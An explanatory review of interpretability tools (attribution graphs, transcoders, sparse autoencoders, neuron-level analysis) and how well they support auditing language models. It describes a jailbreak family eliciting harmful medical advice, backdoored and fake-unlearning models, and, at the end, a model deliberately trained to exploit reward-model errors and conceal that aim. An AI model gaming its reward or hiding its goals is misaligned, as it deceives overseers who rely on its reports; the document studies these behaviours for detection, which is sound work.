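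Earlier work, done by hand, found a two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B similar to the one in Claude. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of question in Llama with a system that groups the nodes and labels the groups automatically. On average, its labels predicted what activated each group about as well as human labels did (a correlation of 0.77, against 0.78) and predicted the group's effect on the output better (0.81, against 0.65). The nodes were neurons, which can form circuits about as sparse as those made of SAE latents.

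### What tracing inherits from the dictionary

An attribution graph made of latents is limited by its dictionary. If the transcoder has no latent for Texas, the Texas step is hidden in an error node. If it has one but narrower latents have absorbed some of its cases, the step may appear under a different label. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent for saying that word. None was active on all 12, and latents became less general as the dictionary grew. Someone comparing the 12 graphs could therefore mistake one mechanism for several.

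Training the dictionary also takes up much of the computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, and that training one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours. Other researchers can then reuse the trained transcoder on any prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that generates these graphs for popular open models.

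Finding features and tracing circuits are partly successive stages of the same work, since researchers train a dictionary and then connect its latents. But an auditor with limited time has to choose between them. An auditor who finds a "deception" latent active in one answer could check whether it fires on other suspicious answers, or trace what activated it and how it affected this one. Circuits made of attention heads are a more direct alternative to dictionaries, because Wang and colleagues found their circuit without training a dictionary.

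## How far can reading circuits one at a time explain a model?

An attribution graph covers one answer to one prompt. The graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" doesn't show how the model writes code, or even how it would answer the same question if it were worded differently. To explain a whole model this way, researchers would need a great many graphs and would have to know what each one leaves out and how far it generalises.

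### Coverage and labour

Lindsey and colleagues report success on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is a rough, subjective estimate. It doesn't measure how much of the model they explained. Even in the successful cases, they write, their discoveries capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

When circuit tracing works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. At that rate, reading 1,000 graphs would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or about six months to a year of full-time work, not counting the time needed to test the interpretations with interventions.

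Arora and colleagues built ADAG to automate the reading of circuits. For each neuron in a graph, it calculates how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, then uses language models to write and score a label for each group.

Ablating the groups had effects that matched their labels. Llama 3.1 8B normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent on the Dallas question. Ablating a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut this to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. A second test used about 150 rewordings of a jailbreak prompt that gets the model to give harmful medical advice. Ablating a group that ADAG linked to safe replies about pills raised the share of harmful answers from 28 to 88 per cent, though incoherent answers also rose,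 from 5 to 21 per cent. Across the rewordings, the jailbreak tended to succeed less often when this group had more influence (a correlation of −0.70), so the finding applies to a family of prompts.

ADAG saves labour, but researchers still choose the number of groups by hand, and it can only describe what is in the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents another way to group and label nodes with less human work.

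Larger models also produce larger circuits. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) describes a method that searches a coarse version of the model's computational graph and then refines the promising parts. On modular arithmetic, the circuits grew from 49 nodes in GPT-2 Small to 347 in Llama 70B, while the share of the model's accuracy that they preserved fell from 97 to 82 per cent. The evidence is weak, because the paper does not report how much the results varied between runs, and the method ignores attention. Even if the results hold up, a person would still have to interpret 347 nodes and 8,923 edges to understand the Llama 70B circuit.

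### Why the model attended where it did

Ameisen and colleagues' graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why the model attended to a particular token. The researchers found many prompts where this made the graphs "essentially useless".

One such prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer, but it doesn't show how the model picked that word. For a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph connects the answer "B" to the "B" beside 1945, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

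Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. A head's attention score depends on two activation vectors, one for the current token and one for the token it might attend to. If each vector is a sum of latents, the score splits into a term for every pair of latents, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each pair contributes

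activation on the current token × activation on the other token × the head's weight for the pair

Suppose an "aunt" latent has an activation of 2 on the second "Aunt", a "name of an aunt or uncle" latent has an activation of 3 on "Sally", and the head's weight for the pair is 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score for attending to "Sally". If 100 latents are active on each token, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort them by the size of their contribution and read the largest.

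In the real model, the heads that carried "Sally" forward seemed to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents from these heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted other typical names for aunts. In the multiple-choice case, the heads attended to tokens where "correct answer" latents were active.

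To work out which heads carried each connection, the team replaced transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream of every layer. This makes steps through the MLP layers nonlinear, so an explanation may apply only to the prompt under study. Tokens also compete for a head's attention, and finding out why a head attended to one token and not the others still takes manual inspection. Error nodes hid part of the computation that led the model to identify 1945 as correct.

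Other groups are also trying to explain why a model attends to a particular token. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) still described the field as lacking tools for this, and proposed one in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a method that finds the signals behind attention in a single run, without a replacement model or patching. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of the small model Qwen3-1.7B that include nodes for attention. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed these graphs.

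Another option is to make attention simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a way to train a model further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. In ten pruned graphs, explaining 90 per cent of the attention-related influence took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. However, the graphs describe the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

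### Errors and silent latents

Error nodes also hide part of the computation, because researchers can't interpret them or trace them back. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph is free of error nodes. The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from something other than errors, so a partly explained node still gets some credit. The replacement score counts only paths from the prompt to the output that contain no error nodes.

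The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because gaps compound along a path. If 80 per cent of the input at each step comes from latents, only 64 per cent of the influence over two steps passes through latents alone. In one representative graph from an 18-layer model, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With ordinary transcoders, which produce longer paths, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

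Pruning makes a graph readable but removes more of the explanation. For one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55, the default setting, lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

Averages also don't show when error nodes cover the most important step on a particular prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a harmful request with odd spelling and capital letters, the model refused it, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness for an auditor, since unusual prompts are often the ones worth investigating.

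Switching to cross-layer transcoders raised these scores the most, and Ameisen and colleagues found that adding latents also helped a great deal, though with diminishing returns. A more recent design change, which lets the number of active latents vary between layers instead of fixing it for each one, had a much smaller effect. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), it raised the average replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008 over 100 prompts, at the same total of 360 latents per token.

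Graphs also normally omit inactive latents. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have "can't answer" latents that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher would need to know what kept those latents inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Such comparisons work well when researchers already have an idea of what might be missing.

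### Latents near the cutoff

Researchers use graphs to predict what will happen when they change a latent. Ameisen and colleagues found that one latent's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. They also compared the effects of the same changes in the original model and in the adjusted replacement model that the graph describes. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers.

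Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, traced some such errors in graphs built from TopK SAEs to the usual assumption that the same latents will stay among the top k after an intervention.

Suppose k is 2 and three latents have scores of 5, 2 and 1.9, so the SAE keeps the first two. Ablating an earlier latent lowers the second score by 0.2, to 1.8. The SAE now keeps the third latent instead of the second, and the activations change from (5, 2, 0) to (5, 0, 1.9). The usual graph predicts (5, 1.8, 0), which misses nearly all of the change.

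Li ablated single latents in five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair covering two neighbouring layers of a small Pythia model. In 74 to 89 per cent of cases, this changed which latents were active in the next layer. Li then proposed a "margin graph", which predicts the change in every latent's score, including the scores of inactive latents, and selects the top k again. The table gives the median error in the predicted activations, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

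| SAEs at layers 3 and 4 | Usual graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia-70M | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| TopK, Pythia-70M trained on deduplicated text | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| ReLU, same deduplicated model | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The problem was small in the ReLU SAEs because their activations rise smoothly from zero. The transcoders behind Anthropic's graphs use JumpReLU, which has a cutoff for each latent, so their activations can also jump. Li did not test JumpReLU or cross-layer transcoders, so the size of the problem in those is unknown.

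The margin graph did worse at predicting the model's output. On a subject-verb agreement task, its average error in predicting changes in the model's preference between verb forms was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one latent replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction shifts more than the model's activation does, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Li's test held that error fixed. Much of the instability may therefore lie in the SAE's description, while the model's computation changes less. Anyone who only needs the new activations can instead rerun the model, which was faster than the margin graph for the numbers of interventions in Li's main timing test.

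The cutoff also makes graphs from different random seeds look less alike. Li expressed the latents of one SAE as combinations of another's, then tried to rebuild the first SAE's graph from the second's. Using all of the second SAE's latents recovered 85 per cent of the graph, but using only its active ones recovered 47 per cent. Adding back the 10 per cent of inactive latents closest to the cutoff made up 73 per cent of the difference. Two graphs can therefore show different latents even when their underlying connections are similar.

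### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit's measured faithfulness depends on what researchers substitute for the activations outside it. Suppose a circuit adds 2 to the right answer's score, and an attention head outside it also adds 2 on every prompt. If researchers set that head's output to zero, the score falls from 4 to 2, and the circuit appears to explain half of the behaviour. If they set the output to its average instead, the score stays at 4, and the circuit appears to explain all of it.

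Real circuits have the same problem. Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87 per cent for the indirect-object circuit by replacing activations with averages over sentences that contain three different names. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC's circuits depended heavily on the replacement prompts. A faithfulness score means little unless the researchers also report how they ablated the rest of the model.

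Several circuits can also pass the same test. If either of two heads can produce the right answer without the other, a circuit with just one of them, whichever it is, is fully faithful and contains nothing unnecessary. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this an OR gate and finds that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function. The backup heads in the indirect-object task are an example. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes on almost every prompt they investigated. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named Michael Jordan's sport, one route depended on Jordan and another on the word "sport".

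Researchers can address this by looking for every route that could produce the behaviour, but they also need to work out what each route computes. Kamath and colleagues asked the same model whether a banana is yellow. They expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with "yellow", but found some heads that responded when the fruit and the colour matched, and others that responded when they did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Both explanations predict the same answers to ordinary questions, so the answers alone could not show which was right.

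### Beyond the original prompts

An explanation can fit every prompt in a study and still be too narrow. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, chooses the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and other existing techniques worked at this size and identified a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that produced the letter.

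Some of the heads seemed to represent an option's place in the list, such as "second item". But this only partly explained their behaviour on a wider range of prompts, including some with random labels in place of the usual letters. Ordinary questions could not have revealed the problem, because in them "B" is always the label of the second option. The model's size was less of an obstacle to explaining the heads than the variety of prompts they respond to.

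A transcoder's weights are the same for every text, so studying them is one way to go beyond individual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used them to study addition, and found that latents for saying a number ending in 5 received input from latents for sums such as "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Outside arithmetic, most connections were hard to understand. Some are side effects of superposition, linking latents whose directions happen to overlap but which are never active together. Researchers can filter these out by keeping only pairs that are active on the same texts, but this also removes real connections in which one latent keeps another inactive.

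### Models trained to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to build models that would be easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

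They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark, then copies the quote type from the second neuron to the end of the string. The nodes are individual neurons and channels of the model, so the circuit can be described without a dictionary of learned features.

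Researchers used another circuit to predict how the model would behave on new inputs. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens. If the signal is 1 on each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05. The researchers therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that the mechanism is not unique to sparse models.

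Gao and colleagues studied three circuits in detail, and understanding each one took about a day of a researcher's time, even though the tasks were simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. The team thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

They have also begun to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other kind of mark. A similar experiment on when to end a line of code with a colon had a weaker effect. These are early results on very small models.

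### Ruling out a harmful circuit

Reading circuits one at a time can prove that a model has a harmful circuit, but finding only harmless ones doesn't prove that it has none. The simplest reason is that a harmful circuit may act on very few prompts. If it acts on one in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has only about a 1 per cent chance of including one that triggers it.

Even with the right prompt, the graph may not show the mechanism. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a harmful mechanism produced an answer. If tracing would reveal such a mechanism a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 7.7 per cent. Nobody has measured how often graphs reveal harmful mechanisms, so this example uses Lindsey and colleagues' overall success rate of a quarter. They say that failing to find problems would be only a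 "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

It is hard to interpret the absence of a latent. In about half of the rhyming poems they studied, researchers found latents for a rhyming word before the model began the line that would end with it, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. In the other half, they found no such latents, so either the model had not planned or the transcoder had no latent for the planned word. More graphs from the same transcoder would not settle this, because they would lack the same latents.

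Auditors can do better than random sampling by choosing prompts likely to trigger the behaviour that worries them. They can also try to show something narrower than that the whole model is safe. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on an important kind of text, such as text involving deception or refusals, and using it as evidence in a safety case. If researchers could explain everything that sparse model does, they could say much more about what is absent, but only for the kinds of prompts it covers.

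## Can neurons be read directly, without a dictionary?

Researchers adopted SAEs because neurons seemed unreadable. In Bricken and colleagues' blind test, the rater could not guess what the median neuron stood for. In 2026, several groups argued that neurons had seemed unreadable because the models were older and the tools were weak, and that neurons in current language models are fairly easy to understand. If they are right, auditors could skip training a dictionary and avoid its reconstruction errors and absorbed latents.

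### The case against superposition

Cammarata, who worked on several early neuron studies and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the boldest version of this argument in October 2026 as a working hypothesis. It holds that a neuron starts with one function and develops related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who read only the final list of inputs would think the neuron had unrelated functions, although each step was small.

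If a layer has too few neurons, superposition predicts that unrelated concepts will share them. Under the hypothesis, Cammarata instead expects each neuron to cover a broader concept, such as many kinds of car. In a layer with more neurons, that broad neuron would divide into neurons for particular kinds.

Cammarata tested whether a shortage of neurons makes them hard to interpret, using InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that featured in much of the early work. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes all had readable neurons. Layers with very few neurons also seemed to stay interpretable, according to Africa's (2026) summary of Cammarata's essay in *David Africa's Shortform*. In the original network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata changed the architecture, but not the size or the training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. A shortage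 of neurons therefore can't fully explain why the original ones were hard to interpret. The result is less informative about language models, which may have many more concepts to store.

Cammarata also reinterprets a famous example that helped introduce the idea of superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it. This weakens the historical case for superposition, but it doesn't affect the evidence from Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, which did learn overlapping directions.

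### Gated neurons

A simple neuron computes one weighted sum and applies a ReLU. Neurons in models such as Llama and Qwen compute two weighted sums of the residual stream x and multiply them, after passing one through a function called SiLU:

activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first sum works as a gate. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector, w, and adds the result to the residual stream.

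| Gate sum | Up sum | Activation | Added to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | 5.7w |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | −5.7w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 | Very little |

A gated neuron can therefore push the residual stream in two opposite directions, and different texts may trigger each one. Cammarata calls these directions the neuron's poles and counts them separately. Pooling them could make a neuron with two clear functions look hard to interpret.

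Reading a neuron's output can also reveal a function that is hard to see from its inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels and on another about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Both times, the neuron promotes the word "John" through its negative pole, by adding −w. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention the name.

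In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. That remainder could matter to an auditor, because a model with 460,000 neurons has 920,000 poles, and 2 to 4 per cent of them is between 18,000 and 37,000.

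The estimates depend on how many weak activations researchers include and what they count as one job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Mistakes can also make a neuron seem to have more unrelated jobs than it does. One tool made this mistake with the Titanic neuron because it considered only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata regards the percentages as a rough guide.

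### Predicting what a neuron will do

A companion study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The team first tested how many neurons matter for a single token. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

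They then traced which earlier neurons drove each firing of a neuron and which later neurons used its output, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect on the model. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

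AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

- In detection, a language model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- In simulation, a model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the test could have repaired.
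- In synthesis, a model wrote text intended to activate the neuron. Some of this text produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is less impressive than it looks, because random text is usually easy to rule out. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 per cent of passages and the predictions are wrong 5 per cent of the time, both when it fires and when it doesn't. Only about 16 per cent of the passages predicted to activate the neuron would then do so. Synthesis is stronger evidence that a description identifies something that activates the neuron, but it can't show that nothing else does. Simulation tests the description's precision, though only for strong activations.

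### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons also compare well with latents as parts of a circuit. Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than latents to explain subject-verb agreement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons were wrong to treat the entries of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream as neurons. Each entry mixes the contributions of many neurons, and there is no particular reason for it to have a meaning. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' own activations, from before the mixing.

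They repeated the subject-verb test on Llama 3.1 8B with sentence pairs such as "The parent" and "The parents". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the model's preference between verb forms, kept the top k as the circuit, and replaced everything else with its average activation. They chose the circuits using 300 pairs for each of four kinds of sentence and tested them on 40 others. The main score was

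faithfulness = (circuit's preference − baseline) / (full model's preference − baseline)

The baseline is the preference that remains when every unit is set to its average value. For example, if the baseline is 0, the full model's preference is 4, and the circuit's preference is 3.6, then faithfulness is 0.9. The team also ablated only the circuit, which should bring the preference close to the baseline if the circuit includes everything important.

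Using activations instead of MLP outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents when the team estimated effects by averaging gradients, as Marks and colleagues had. When the team used a different estimate, RelP, the circuits were about as small as those from SAEs trained on MLP outputs. RelP treats each non-linear step as a fixed multiplication for a given prompt and takes one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests.

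The SAE circuits had an advantage because reconstruction errors could again count as nodes, and neurons leave no such error in the MLP layers. But the result concerns the size of circuits, and a circuit of 200 units is useful only if people can interpret the units. On questions like the one about Dallas, small groups of neurons carried the intermediate steps, and changing those neurons altered the model's answer.

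### Detection, steering and fine-tuned models

Shone and Dunlap did their work in Anthropic's Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers. In the first part, they addressed three objections to studying neurons: that one neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that each fact is spread over many neurons.

The researchers interpreted each neuron's output with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how changes at one layer affect the words a model is likely to produce. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. When the researchers moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

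The 1 per cent figure covers only what a neuron adds at one time, so a neuron whose two poles have unrelated functions could still pass. The figure also depends on the lens, which averages over many tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noisy estimates from some tokens corrupt this average, and they have developed a version that discards most of them.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. An AI agent or a similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them, their descriptions and their effects on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents also fell short of trained classifiers in Google DeepMind's test on harmful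 requests, and neurons don't yet solve that problem.

Neurons worked better for steering, where adding a chosen neuron's output vector changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* describes a related method that can identify the neurons behind some behaviours from as few as eight pairs of contrasting prompts.

For auditing, neurons have the advantage that researchers can compare the same neuron before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights, but neuron 2,760 in layer 28 is still the same unit. Shone and Dunlap made this comparison for models with hidden triggers, models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, and models that had picked up a trait from apparently unrelated data. They found that fine-tuning mostly reused functions the neurons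 already had, and that the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods hid the knowledge without removing it. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, says that some of the models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers instead of the answer letters, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions whose answers they had known before. In some models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought some suppressed answers back to first place. With two of the forgetting methods, the researchers recovered many answers by removing a single direction from the model's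 activations, so directions were useful as well as neurons.

### Weak activations and human judgement

Most descriptions of neurons rely on strong activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a small percentage of its effect, and that weaker activations often come from quite different inputs. They therefore describe a neuron as a weighted combination of concepts.

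Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This may be compatible with the earlier result. If a neuron processes a billion tokens, its top 3 per cent contains 30 million of them, and the few dozen strongest examples could be unlike most of the rest. A good description should therefore predict activity throughout that range.

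The meaning of a neuron's output could also depend on how strongly the neuron fires. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering direction that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. A neuron always writes along the same line, so its weak firings might not be milder versions of its strong ones. However, Hewitt trained the direction to behave this way, and it is unclear how often a model's own neurons do. The same problem applies to SAE latents.

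Deciding whether two jobs are related also takes judgement, and a rater who expects one to be an offshoot of the other can often find a connection. To check for this, researchers could show raters unlabelled groups of texts, some from a single neuron and others mixed at random from different neurons. If raters found the random groups just as coherent, a figure of 90 per cent would be little evidence that a neuron's jobs are related. Researchers could also record neurons throughout training and check whether each new job grew out of an existing one.

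### Larger models use more neurons

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most direct criticism so far. It measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent. In every family of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
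|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These totals show that explaining everything a large model does on even one token would be an enormous task. They are consistent with Arora and colleagues' circuits of 200 neurons, because choosing between "is" and "are" takes far less of a model than predicting text in general. The totals don't show that individual neurons are hard to understand. inneratom-ai has not yet published its planned test of Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent.

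The same study points out that Tigges and colleagues left each layer's shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share they kept from about 8 to 18 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent.

Routing may also make experts' neurons look more selective. If a router sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will fire mostly on legal text whatever they compute. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective as routing did. The effect may be weaker in the model Goodfire studied, where routing depends less on the token.

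### Does the residual stream still need a dictionary?

Even if every neuron has one clear function, the residual stream could still be in superposition, because it has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors also cites evidence from a method for splitting a model's weights into working parts, which found fewer active parts than there were neurons.

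A dictionary could then still help read what the residual stream contains at one point, while neurons would explain how MLP layers change it. According to Africa, Cammarata found that SAEs mostly rediscovered existing neurons. But most of the latents Templeton and colleagues sampled from Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream did not closely match any neuron in an earlier layer. A latent may combine the outputs of several neurons or represent something that attention heads wrote. Neuron labels alone would not identify such a combination.

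### What a fair comparison would require

To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would need to analyze the same MLP layers of the same model, once with neurons and once with a transcoder or an SAE. They would first measure how much the model's loss rises when they keep only a given number of neurons or latents, and repeat this for different numbers. Otherwise, a dictionary could seem simpler only because it leaves more of the computation in its error.

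The same agents should then describe both kinds of unit, with equal time and the same number of examples. Passages that should not activate a unit should resemble those that do, and the tests should include weak activations and both positive and negative activations of a neuron. Testing random directions too would show how much of each score comes from the agents' skill at writing descriptions. Tigges and colleagues already use random directions as a baseline for neurons.

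Researchers should also test both approaches on a practical task with a known answer. One option is to repeat Marks and colleagues' experiment on the profession classifier. The experiment failed with neurons, but it used a 70-million-parameter model and predated the recent methods for describing neurons. The new task would need a subtler cue than gendered words. The comparison should include the computing power needed to train the dictionary and the time people spend choosing which units to change.

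## Which tools find behaviours planted in test models?

Auditors who find nothing wrong with an ordinary model seldom learn whether they missed something. So researchers train a model to have a particular bad behaviour, then ask people or AI agents who don't know what it is to investigate. Because the researchers know which behaviour they planted, they can compare tools by how often each one helps auditors find it.

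### The blind auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test built around reward models. Developers train these models to imitate human ratings, then use them to score a chatbot's answers while training it. A chatbot with information about a reward model's errors could exploit them to score highly without giving better answers.

Researchers invented 52 scoring errors for reward models, for example that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that presented the errors as fact, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours are linked only by the documents' claim that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general aim of getting high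 scores from reward models. At first its responses readily revealed this aim, so the researchers also trained it to hide its reasons.

Four teams that knew none of this then investigated the model, with different levels of access to it and to a sample of its training data. After an open-ended period, each team received one of the behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with access to the data succeeded, and the one without it failed.

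The best-performing team used an SAE:

1. They gave the model text such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors".
2. They looked through the active latents and found one that seemed to be about biases in reward models.
3. They read the training texts that activated this latent most strongly, which led them to the planted documents.

One researcher found the documents this way in 90 minutes. A team could then get the full list of errors by reading the documents or by asking the model what it knew about reward models.

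### How much depended on the training data?

The researchers first thought the SAE had extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. They then found that a semantic search, which ranks training documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, found the planted documents just as well when given the same sentence. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving badly, so in this case the SAE may have been an indirect way of searching the data.

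The SAE was more useful when the auditor started from the behaviour itself. A search for text similar to the chocolate omelette recipe found only other recipes. But while the model wrote the recipe, latents about reward-model biases were active alongside latents about cooking. Switching the bias latents on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

Anthropic later replaced the human teams with an AI agent. The agent succeeded with an SAE trained on the planted documents but failed with one trained on other text, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). A developer could include a real model's training data when training an SAE, but Anthropic warns that there may be no small set of documents that fully explains a real fault.

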